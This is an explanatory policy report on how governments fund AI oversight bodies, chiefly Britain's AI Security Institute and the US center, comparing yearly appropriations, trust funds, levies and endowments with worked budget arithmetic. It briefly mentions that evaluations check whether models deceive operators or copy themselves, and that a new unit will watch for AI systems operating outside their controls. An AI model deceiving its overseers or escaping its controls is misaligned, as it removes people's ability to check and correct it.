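# How to fund AI oversight bodies so that their budgets keep pace with AI

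## What AI oversight bodies do and the four ways to fund them

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly mandated institution that tests AI models, sets standards for them or enforces safety rules. Britain opened the first state-backed one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which includes the president's preferred term for AI. The shorter name "the US center" is used here.

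Politicians set the budgets of both offices. The companies the offices examine, the frontier developers that train the most capable AI models, can raise their own spending whenever investors and customers allow it. A government that wants its overseers to keep up has four ways to fund them. It can vote the money every year (an annual appropriation), dedicate a stream of revenue to the work and hold it in a separate account (a trust fund), charge the industry (a levy), or invest a lump sum and let the institution live on the returns (an endowment).

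### What the money buys

Testing is the core of an oversight body's work. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the British institute the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers check whether it helps a novice carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, whether a determined user can get round its safeguards, and whether it deceives its operators or copies itself. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The department also planned for testing after release, drawing on usage data and incident reports, because some harms only show up once millions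 of people use a system.

Much of the research is about the tests themselves, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Oversight bodies also write technical standards, and under some proposals they would also collect incident reports.

Only some oversight bodies can enforce rules. The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", and the institute takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The US center likewise works through voluntary agreements with companies. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, provides for fines on companies that supply general-purpose models. This difference affects funding because it is much easier to bill a company that cannot refuse inspection.

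The most detailed price list comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo proposing a much larger version of the US center. It puts the running cost at $67–155 million a year and the cost of setting up at $155–275 million, at a time when the center had $10 million a year. The money would go on three main things:

- **Specialist staff.** The plan calls for 80 to 150 technical people who could earn far more at the companies they would be testing, so it asks for special hiring powers, higher pay scales and retention bonuses.
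- **Computing power.** The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, against the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The estimate dates from 2025, and tests of AI agents that work for hours at a stretch probably need more.
- **Secure facilities.** Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Others use secret data on nuclear weapons design. The federation therefore wants a core site with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by foreign states.

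The items on this list are awkward to fund for two reasons. Setup costs roughly twice as much as a year of operation, and the money is needed years before the facility is useful. Wages depend on what AI companies pay, which no budget office controls.

### Money by yearly vote

Most of the American budget terms below follow *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An annual appropriation is money that a legislature approves for an agency for one budget year. For example, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US center for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026.

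US agencies start preparing a budget request about ten months before the president sends it to Congress in February, and the fiscal year it covers starts that October. An AI oversight body that began drafting its fiscal 2028 request in the spring of 2026 had to guess what it would be testing in September 2028, nearly two and a half years ahead. Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation if a need is too urgent to wait, but the agency has to persuade it to do so.

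An authorization is a law that signals intent and permits spending up to a stated level, but only an appropriation provides the money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the US center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. At either level, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it could appropriate less. The center did not need a law of its own to receive its $10 million. Even if Congress appropriated every authorized dollar, the center's budget would double once and then stay flat for five years.

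Congress often does not finish its appropriations by October 1. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally continues last year's funding level until a set date or until the regular bills pass. Congress enacted one on September 2, 2026, which keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 levels through December 11. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing resolutions were designed to be stopgap measures* puts the total since fiscal 1998 at 141, about five a year. Continuing resolutions have funded the government for a whole year four times, most recently in 2025.

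Continuing resolutions are a nuisance for an ordinary office, which has to delay hiring and contracts. Even the Pentagon, which has worked under them in all but 12 of the last 49 years, had delays and higher costs in the programs that GAO reviewed in *Defense Budget* (2026). They are worse for an agency whose work is expanding, because they usually bar spending on activities that the previous year's budget did not cover. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists this ban on "new starts" among the standard provisions. The ban would usually apply to a new testing program that an oversight body needs because a new kind of model has arrived.

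Congress can cancel money it has already appropriated by passing a law called a rescission. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can propose a rescission and withhold the funds for up to 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does not agree in that time, the agency gets the money back. In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Rescissions Act of 2025*, the first rescission bill passed under the 1974 procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

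The Corporation for Public Broadcasting took one of the larger cuts, losing $535 million for each of fiscal 2026 and 2027. The American Action Forum judged in *Congress approves $9 billion rescissions package* that this would effectively end the corporation's federal funding. Congress had appropriated the money in advance, which gives an agency time to plan but did not stop a later majority from taking it back.

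A president can also try to cancel funding without a new law. In a "pocket rescission", the president proposes the cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days to consider the request are over. The White House tried this with State Department funds in the summer of 2025, and a companion Congressional Research Service paper concluded that the funds would probably lapse.

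### Trust funds, levies and endowments

The other three structures all try, in different ways, to get an agency out of the yearly vote.

A trust fund is a government account that receives earmarked revenue, which a law has dedicated to one purpose, and may spend it only on that purpose. In the United States, for example, Social Security uses payroll taxes to pay pensions. In US budgeting, a trust fund is any account that a statute labels a trust fund, and except in rare cases the government has none of the duties that a private trustee owes a beneficiary. GAO explains that some trust fund receipts carry a permanent appropriation, so an agency can spend them without a new vote each year.

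Earmarking revenue for a purpose does not by itself let an agency spend it without Congress's approval each year. Fines and penalties from federal offenders go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for compensation and services to victims, but an appropriations bill sets how much can be spent from the fund each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets the figure at $1.95 billion.

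A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund its oversight. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, sets a budget each year and divides the bill among the financial firms it regulates. This is called cost recovery, because the regulator resets the levy every year to cover its actual costs. Every levy has a base, the quantity used to calculate the charge. For AI, the base might be a developer's revenue, the computing power it uses or the number of models it releases.

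A user fee is a charge for a particular service, such as the review of an application or, in GAO's example, entry to a national park. According to GAO's glossary, American agencies must hand fees to the Treasury's general fund unless a law lets them keep the money, and they also need legal authority to spend it. So a law that only lets an AI oversight body charge developers would not fund the body. A fee for voluntary testing has a further weakness, since a company that dislikes the price can decline the test.

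An endowment is a sum invested so that its returns pay for an institution over many years. The Nobel Foundation has paid for its prizes out of Alfred Nobel's invested fortune since 1901. A spending rule fixes how much the institution may draw each year. Under a rule of 4 percent, a $1 billion endowment pays out $40 million in its first year. Whoever sets it up therefore has to find 25 years' worth of spending on day one, which may be why governments seldom fund agencies this way. GAO's glossary has no entry for the word. After that first payment, the budget follows the investments, whatever happens to the work. (How endowments and levies behave when costs grow quickly is a question of arithmetic, and a later section works through it.)

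Real agencies mix these. A levy can feed a trust fund, and a legislature can top up a fee-funded regulator with appropriations.

### Stability, growth and protection

Three tests help compare the structures. Stability is how steady funding is from one year to the next. Growth is whether funding rises with the body's workload. Protection is whether anyone outside the body can take or withhold its money.

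Stability and growth can conflict. The US center had $10 million a year in mid-2025 and still had $10 million in November 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is very stable, but it is a poor result for an office whose subject changed as much as AI did over those months. Budget growth should be judged against how many models need testing, how hard the tests are, and what the testers could earn elsewhere, because general inflation reflects little of this.

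Yearly votes can sometimes raise a budget quickly. In October 2026 the British government gave its institute an additional £120 million, as HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Neither a levy nor an endowment would have produced that sum so quickly without a change in its terms. But the increase depended on ministers wanting it.

A dedicated fund can run short because it is insolvent or because it has been raided. A fund is insolvent when its income and balance no longer cover what it owes. A raid is the taking, redirecting or withholding of money that the law had dedicated to one purpose. When the Senate committee wrote that it was worried about the Crime Victims Fund's health, its concern was income, and it had the Justice Department remind prosecutors that fines and penalties can go to the fund. If Congress instead spent the balance on something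 unrelated, that would be a raid. Legal protection for the account can guard against raids, but insolvency calls for a better source of revenue or smaller commitments. A raid can also make insolvency more likely, because it leaves the fund with less to fall back on when income drops.

### Independence from the companies that pay

The fourth concern is independence from the industry. An overseer funded by companies may come to depend on their goodwill, which can lead to capture, where a regulator's decisions favor the industry it regulates. The danger depends a good deal on how the funding is designed, because a company that must pay a charge fixed by law has much less leverage than one that can stop paying.

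Voluntary support is therefore the more worrying kind, and it need not be cash. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, is to get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, and it does not regulate either company, but an oversight body funded the same way would get up to two-thirds of its resources from firms whose models it had to judge.

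Public funding does not guarantee independence either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the tax-funded US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had already stopped publishing its research, and critics feared its findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money. OpenAI, whose models the center exists to assess, had by then asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

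## What governments have spent on AI oversight since 2023

Britain has put far more money into testing AI models than the United States, but its plan until October 2026 was to give the AI Security Institute slightly less each year than in 2025-26. The table lists the sums governments have announced and the periods they cover.

| Body | Money | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | From 2023 | Initial funding |
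| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025-26 | Budgeted |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Planned in October 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | No years announced | Announced in October 2026 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | No years announced | Announced in October 2026 |
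| US center | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| US center | Fiscal 2026 rate | October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Stopgap law |
| US center | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorization bill, through committee in June 2026 |
| US center | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Amendment, withdrawn |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million in total | Five years from 2024-25 | Federal budget of 2024 |
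| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | From early 2026 | National AI Plan of December 2025 |

The rows can't be meaningfully added together because some are appropriations, others are plans, and one is an amendment that its sponsor withdrew.

### Britain

The British government started with £100 million for a taskforce in 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. At the launch, the science department promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024-25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The promise was generous for a new public body, but it did not include any increases.

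The Treasury's Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the UK's AI Security Institute £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Four months later, the science department published the institute's yearly budgets, which were £66 million in 2025-26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). This was a cut of 9 percent followed by a freeze. With inflation at 2 percent, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6 percent less than the first.

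The department explains in a footnote that the money is meant "to maintain current operations", and it seems not to have planned for those operations to change. Of the nine organizations and programs in the same table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programs have lower figures for 2029-30 than for 2025-26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, goes from £184 million to £400 million, and the department adds that it will look for chances to give that agency more. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget for the period, so affordability can't have been the main obstacle to giving it more.

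DSIT also describes the yearly figures as a guide, and reserves the right to move money between years and away from programs that underspend or perform poorly. The institute is a directorate of the department and has no separate legal status to protect its budget from such decisions. It could also gain money if another program underspent.

The plan lasted almost exactly a year. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million, half as much again as the four-year allocation. The statement doesn't give the years the money covers, although it does give a yearly rate for a smaller item, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The difference matters a good deal for anyone trying to hire:

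- Spread evenly over all four years of the plan, the increase brings the institute to £90 million a year. But nearly seven months of the first year had already gone by the time of the announcement.
- Spread over the three years from 2027-28, it brings the institute to £100 million a year, about 50 percent above 2025-26.
- Spent entirely in 2027-28, it gives the institute £180 million for one year and then drops it back to £60 million.

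A one-year surge in funding would suit computing equipment or a secure facility, but it would be a poor way to pay for researchers, who want to know whether their jobs will exist in 2029.

At the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used, £100 million is about $134 million and £60 million is about $80 million. Both fall within the $67–155 million running cost that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for a full-sized American center, though £60 million is near the bottom of the range. By that estimate, Britain's institute was adequately funded for the work as the federation saw it in 2025.

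The institute's work had grown by then. Twelve days before the Treasury's announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. It was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers were considering new ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and these reports would need to be read and investigated. When the department drew up its flat budget, "current operations" included none of this work.

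The increase also followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which Hürriyet Daily News linked to the pressure on governments. This does not prove that the incidents caused the increase, but the timing fits a familiar pattern in which budgets rise after a scare.

Some new money went to related bodies instead. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That is oversight work by most definitions. The unit will need many of the same specialists as the institute, so the two could end up competing for staff with each other as well as with the companies.

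The £200 million in credits for the biosecurity lab should be counted separately from the cash. The credits buy computation on the donors' own models, at prices the donors set, and can't be used to pay a biologist's salary. They also probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic less than £200 million to provide.

### The United States

The US center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 is a maximum, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could give it less. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the appropriations bill, which directs "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST but "up to" $10 million to the center.

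The center's maximum funding was about half of 1 percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, that year. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise the center's funding but didn't name a figure. The organizations included a software trade association and the business software company Workday.

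The House authorization bill also leaves the budget figure open, though the science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle it later. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew his $100 million amendment and another that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, Roll Call reported. With the cap in place, the center might not be able to hire many more testers even with a larger budget.

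Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft framework that would write the center into law, set safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. This could give the center a more prominent place in legislation, but it would tie the center's future to the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws, one of the most contested questions in American AI policy.

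Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a regular budget for the center. As of December 5, the stopgap law was due to expire on December 11. The same package had extended other programs to that date, including the law that lets companies share information on cyber threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The House and Senate proposals for the full year give only a rough idea of what the center will get. A summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding local projects that members of Congress requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12, and its summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for the center. That would be a steep fall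 from $1.85 billion, but the two totals may not cover the same accounts.

Budget proposals for other science agencies can differ widely in a single year. The National Science Foundation had $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the president asked for about $4 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee about $8.8 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The group also describes growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying or redirecting money, or failing to spend it as Congress directed. An agency head planning a year's hiring under these conditions has to allow for a budget that could halve, and for money that arrives late even when Congress approves it.

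### Other governments

Canada's C$50 million over five years gives its institute C$10 million a year, which is similar in scale to the US center's funding. Australia's A$29.9 million is start-up funding.

The European Union is harder to compare because its AI Office is part of the European Commission and does much more than testing, including enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. That is near the top of the 80 to 150 technical staff the Federation of American Scientists wanted for an American center, but the Commission's figure also includes lawyers, economists and administrators.

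### How fast the work is growing

No government publishes a measure of its oversight workload. The available substitutes come from research groups and measure the models more directly than the work of testing them.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the best documented measure of AI's growth. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, found in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows 64- to 125-fold in three years.

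The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown nearly as quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models to find the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling every year, and the newest models in the study were ahead of the trend.

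There are also more models to test. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first trained with over 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. The count somewhat overstates the testing burden, because more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and testers can reasonably skip models that are well behind the frontier.

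The cost of an evaluation varies widely with what it involves. Running existing tests can be cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 trials of AI agents, covering nine models and nine sets of tests, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a trial.

Most of the human hours in testing go into building new tests. Rein and colleagues (2025), in *HCAST*, timed skilled workers on their tasks so that a model's success on them would be meaningful. The 563 attempts took more than 1,500 hours, or just under three hours each. Had each task taken a working week, the same number of attempts would have taken about 22,500 hours, or roughly eleven people working for a year. Testers can save time by timing fewer people or by estimating, with some loss of accuracy. But as models handle longer tasks, a test hard enough to be informative takes longer to write, check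 and calibrate.

### Budgets against workload

The next table compares these growth rates with those of the budgets. The budget rates are averages over the whole period, although the money would arrive in one or two jumps.

| Measure | Average growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 300 to 400 percent | 2010 to 2024 |
| Length of tasks that models complete | About 230 percent | 2019 to 2025 |
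| UK institute, October 2025 plan | −2 percent | 2025-26 to 2029-30 |
| UK institute, with the extra £120 million spread over the last three years | 11 percent | 2025-26 to 2029-30 |
| US center, if Congress appropriates the authorized $20 million | 12 percent | Fiscal 2026 to 2032 |
| US center, under the withdrawn $100 million amendment | 47 percent | Fiscal 2026 to 2032 |

Even the amendment that Obernolte withdrew would have left the US center growing far more slowly than the models it tests.

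Budgets don't necessarily need to triple every year. Training compute is a weak guide to the cost of testing, since a model that took five times as much compute to build doesn't need five times as many test questions. Task length is a better guide because it directly affects the labor needed to make tests, but only for work that involves long tasks. A test of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, doesn't get longer each year.

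AI may also make testers much more productive. The Cabinet Office reported that two government pilots using frontier models had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential security flaws in official systems. Much of an oversight body's work on cyberattacks looks similar, and models can write test questions, run trials and read transcripts. The budget an oversight body needs depends heavily on how much these tools raise testers' output. If the hours needed for testing grew as fast as task length, and AI tools doubled each tester's output every year, the budget would still have to grow by about 64 percent a year. If the tools tripled output every year, about 9 percent would be enough, which is less than the British institute stands to get with its extra £120 million.

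Using AI for this is cheap, but a model can misjudge another model's answers, so somebody has to check the AI's work. The people who can catch such errors are the same scarce specialists whose pay the companies are driving up, so this part of the budget is unlikely to shrink.

Budgets also leave out what oversight bodies get for free. Early access to an unreleased model can be worth more to a tester than several million pounds, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. Governments can also share work. The British institute tested the newest models after working with the US government as well as with developers. Two bodies that divide the tests between them get more from the same money if they trust each other's results.

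## The arithmetic of endowments and levies when costs grow fast

An oversight body's budget may need to grow by 9 to 64 percent a year, depending on how much AI tools speed up testing. An endowment can keep pace with costs forever only if its investments grow faster than the costs do, and even 9 percent a year is a higher return than most investors would plan on. Whether a levy keeps pace depends on how fast its base grows.

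### How large an endowment has to be

Suppose an oversight body spends S this year and draws its money at the start of each year. Its costs grow at a rate g and its investments earn r. Next year's budget will be S(1 + g), but the government can set aside less than that today, because the money earns a year's return before anyone spends it. It needs S(1 + g)/(1 + r). Call the ratio (1 + g)/(1 + r) q. The third year then needs S × q², the fourth S × q³, and the whole endowment is

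E = S × (1 + q + q² + q³ + …)

When g is below r, q is less than 1, so each later year is cheaper to fund today than the one before it. The series then adds up to S/(1 − q), which is the same as

E = S(1 + r)/(r − g)

If costs grow at a rate g that equals or exceeds the endowment's rate of return r, the money needed today to fund any future year is at least as much as this year's budget, so no finite endowment can cover costs indefinitely. The comparison is valid only if both rates include inflation or both exclude it.

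With r at 5 percent and g at 2 percent, a budget of £100 million a year, which is what the British institute would have if ministers spread its extra money over three years, needs an endowment of 100 × 1.05/0.03, or £3.5 billion. After paying out the first £100 million, the fund has £3.4 billion left, which earns 5 percent and becomes £3.57 billion, 2 percent more than it started with. The next budget is also 2 percent larger, so at these rates the fund can cover the budget forever.

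The price climbs steeply as g gets close to r. The table keeps the same first-year budget and the same 5 percent return.

| Growth in costs per year | Endowment that pays forever | Full years that £3.5 billion pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | £3.5 billion | No limit |
| 4 percent | £10.5 billion | 42 |
| 5 percent | No finite sum | 35 |
| 9 percent | No finite sum | 22 |
| 30 percent | No finite sum | 10 |
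| 64 percent | No finite sum | 6 |

At 30 percent growth, the shortfall is hard to see coming. The fund opens its fifth year with £3.57 billion, more than it began with, so a board that watched only the balance would have no reason to worry. Paying the tenth budget of £1.06 billion leaves £567 million, which grows to £595 million, but the eleventh year costs £1.38 billion. Doubling the original endowment to £7 billion would cover only three more years.

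Better investing doesn't help much either. Yale's endowment, among the most successful, earned 9.4 percent a year over the decade to June 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Yale Endowment Returns 11.1% in Fiscal 2025, Tempered by Buyouts, Real Estate*. At that rate, £3.5 billion would cover eleven years of costs growing 30 percent a year, instead of ten.

When costs grow slowly, though, the price depends heavily on the assumed return. Universities comparable to Princeton aim for 8.1 percent on average, according to the investment manager TIFF's *A Cautionary Tale?*, which describes how Princeton has lowered its own, higher assumption. At 8.1 percent, a £100 million budget growing by 2 percent needs only about £1.8 billion, half the earlier price. A finance ministry would find that figure attractive, but if the fund then earned 5 percent, it would run out in its 25th year.

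Recent returns are a poor guide to what return an endowment should assume. The median college endowment earned 16.2 percent in fiscal 2026, according to Cambridge Associates figures reported in The Bowdoin Orient's *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (2026). Stanford earned 31.7 percent that year and MIT 10.3 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*. Yale earned only 0.8 percent in 2022. An endowment set up at the end of a year like 2026 might have to buy its investments at high prices.

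A fund could tie its returns to the overseer's costs by holding a lot of AI shares, which would probably do well in the years when testers became expensive. But this would also give the overseer a financial stake in the companies it judges, and the benefit doesn't seem worth that conflict of interest.

### Spending rules

The formula assumes the same return every year, but real funds' returns vary, so the spending rule determines how that variation affects the budget.

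The usual starting point is Tobin's *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), which describes a university's trustees as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". On this view, an endowment's income is the amount the institution can spend every year indefinitely while the fund continues to support the same set of activities. The institution adds activities only after new gifts arrive. Hansmann's *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) quotes the passage and notes that Tobin was interpreting what trustees believe and did not clearly endorse that view.

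Tobin's standard, that an endowment should keep supporting "the same set of activities", is not enough for an AI oversight body. A fund could meet it by paying for the tests of 2026 forever, and the body would still have to find other money for every new kind of test.

Four rules cover most of what institutions do in practice:

- **Fixed percentage.** The budget is a set share of the fund's current value, often 4 or 5 percent.
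- **Moving average.** The budget is a set share of the fund's average value over several years, usually three. Brown and Tiu (2013), in *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance*, examined more than 800 college endowments and found this rule in about three-quarters of cases.
- **Inflation only.** The budget is last year's budget plus inflation, whatever the fund is worth.
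- **The 80/20 rule.** The budget is 80 percent of last year's spending plus 20 percent of what a fixed percentage would give, with an adjustment for inflation.

Yale is the best-known user of the 80/20 rule, although Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Endowment Spending Rules*, trace this type of rule to Stanford. Leaving inflation aside, they write it as

Budget this year = 0.8 × last year's budget + 0.2 × α × last year's opening fund value

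where α is the long-run spending rate. Yale has changed the numbers over time. Hansmann described a version that put 70 percent on past spending and 30 percent on a 4.5 percent rate. By 1999 the rate was 5 percent, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Yale endowment tops 7 bil after decade of strong growth* (1999) reported, and Elm Wealth (2021), an investment firm, gives 5.25 percent for the 2010s. A foundation at the University of Georgia uses 80/20 with a 4 percent rate, and its *Spending Policy* limits the yearly inflation adjustment to between 0 and 6 percent.

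NACUBO's *2024 NCSE Public Tables Spending Rates*, from the association of college business officers, puts the average spending rate of American college endowments for 2015 to 2024 between 4.0 and 4.8 percent of a fund's opening value. If a fund spends 4 percent of its opening value each year and earns 5 percent on the rest, the fund and its budget can both grow by 0.8 percent a year, which is less than ordinary inflation.

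### What a 25 percent market fall does to the budget

Large falls do happen. In fiscal 2009 Yale lost 24.6 percent and Harvard 27.3 percent, according to Harvard Magazine's *Yale endowment rises modestly* (2010).

A hypothetical endowment of £2.5 billion has been paying £100 million a year, or 4 percent. Just before the next budget, a market fall cuts its value to £1.875 billion. The comparison assumes that there is no inflation, that later returns exactly replace a 4 percent draw, and that every rule uses the latest value of the fund. The table shows the resulting budgets in millions of pounds.

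| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Three-year average | 92 | 83 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 80/20 | 95 | 91 | 88 | 83 | About 75 |
| Inflation only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A fixed percentage passes on the whole fall in the endowment's value at once, so an oversight body that spent most of its money on salaries would have to dismiss about a quarter of its staff. The 80/20 rule gives managers several years to reduce staff through resignations and unfilled posts. They get a little longer because Yale applies its rule to earlier endowment values. Yale's return for the year to June 2025 was due to start reaching the operating budget in July 2026, according to the university's financial report.

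Smoothing shrinks the fund, because the body keeps spending money that the fund no longer earns. Under the 80/20 rule, the extra spending in this example totals about £100 million, compared with £25 million under the three-year average. Taking £100 million out of the fund lowers every later budget by about £4 million, so the long-run budget is closer to £71 million.

The inflation-only rule is the extreme case. A £100 million budget is now 5.3 percent of the fund, which earns enough to replace only 4 percent, so the money runs out in the 34th year. Brown and Tiu make the same point more generally, that such a rule makes the budget predictable but worsens the fund's decline when markets fall.

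Smoothing also slows increases, which is a drawback for a body whose work grows quickly. If the £2.5 billion fund doubled overnight, the fixed percentage would double the budget to £200 million, but the 80/20 rule would raise it to only £120 million in the first year.

Smoothing matters even more for new money. Avery and colleagues traced a single addition to a fund under an 80/20 type of rule with a 5 percent rate and zero investment returns. The yearly payout from the addition peaked between five and ten years later and never reached 5 percent of the sum. The British institute's extra £120 million would have produced less than £6 million a year on those terms. As an appropriation spread over three years, it provides £40 million a year.

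Endowments also change their spending rules. Half of those that Brown and Tiu studied did so at least once between 2003 and 2011, and roughly one in three made temporary extra appropriations on top of the rule after the 2008 crash. University boards can do this because the decision is theirs. In a public endowment, the decision might belong to ministers, who could tighten the rule as well as relax it in a bad year.

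### Three kinds of levy

A levy doesn't need a lump sum, so a government can start one with much less money than an endowment requires. How well the levy keeps up with costs depends on what the law fixes.

**A fixed cash charge.** Suppose four frontier developers each pay £25 million, and the resulting £100 million covers all of the oversight body's costs at first. Revenue then grows only if more companies start to pay or the legislature raises the charge. If costs grow by 30 percent a year, the levy covers 77 percent of them after one year, 46 percent after three and 7 percent after ten. Even if costs grow by only 2 percent a year, it covers 82 percent after ten years. Linking the charge to inflation would make up for the slower cost growth, but not for growth of 30 percent a year.

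**A percentage of a growing base.** Let the rate be p, the base B, and the base's growth rate b. After t years the levy raises pB(1 + b)^t, and the share of costs it covers is

Coverage after t years = coverage at the start × ((1 + b)/(1 + g))^t

The levy therefore grows faster than costs only when b exceeds g, whatever the starting rate. Take a 0.2 percent levy on companies with combined revenue of £50 billion, which again raises £100 million. If costs grow at 30 percent a year and the companies' revenue at 10 percent, the levy covers 43 percent of costs after five years. If revenue grows at 50 percent instead, the levy raises about twice what the body needs by then. When b is below g, a high starting rate only delays the shortfall. A levy that begins by raising 20 percent more than costs, on a base that grows at 20 percent a year, falls behind 30 percent cost growth in a little over two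 years.

A levy can also grow too fast, depending on its base. Training compute has been growing at least fourfold a year, so a fixed charge per unit of compute that raised £100 million this year would raise at least £6.4 billion three years later if that growth continued, and legislators would soon change the rate. Revenue is a steadier base, but a 25 percent drop in the companies' revenue would cut the levy by 25 percent, just as a market crash cuts the payout from an endowment that spends a fixed percentage of its value. Charging on a three-year average of revenue would spread the drop out, but the levy would also respond more slowly to growth.

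**Cost recovery.** The yearly reset makes p = costs/base, so coverage is 100 percent by construction, whatever g turns out to be.

This holds only if the regulator bills for the coming year. If it bills for last year's costs, and costs grow at rate g, it collects 1/(1 + g) of what it needs. At 2 percent growth the gap is 2 percent of the budget, which a well-run agency would hardly notice. At 30 percent growth it is 23 percent of the budget, every year.

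Cost recovery also moves the strain onto the companies. In the example with £50 billion of revenue, if costs grow at 30 percent and revenue at 10 percent, the bill rises from 0.2 percent of the companies' revenue to 0.46 percent after five years and 1.06 percent after ten. That might still be affordable, but as the share grows, the companies have more reason to lobby against the budget. If a minister or a legislative committee has to approve that budget, the body is back to arguing over money every year, even though taxpayers aren't paying.

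### When one of a few payers leaves

A levy on frontier developers would have few payers, unlike most industry levies, so one company's departure would substantially raise the bills of the rest. If four companies split a £100 million cost-recovery levy equally and one leaves, the other three each pay £33.3 million instead of £25 million, a rise of a third. If a second leaves, the remaining two each pay £50 million, double the original bill.

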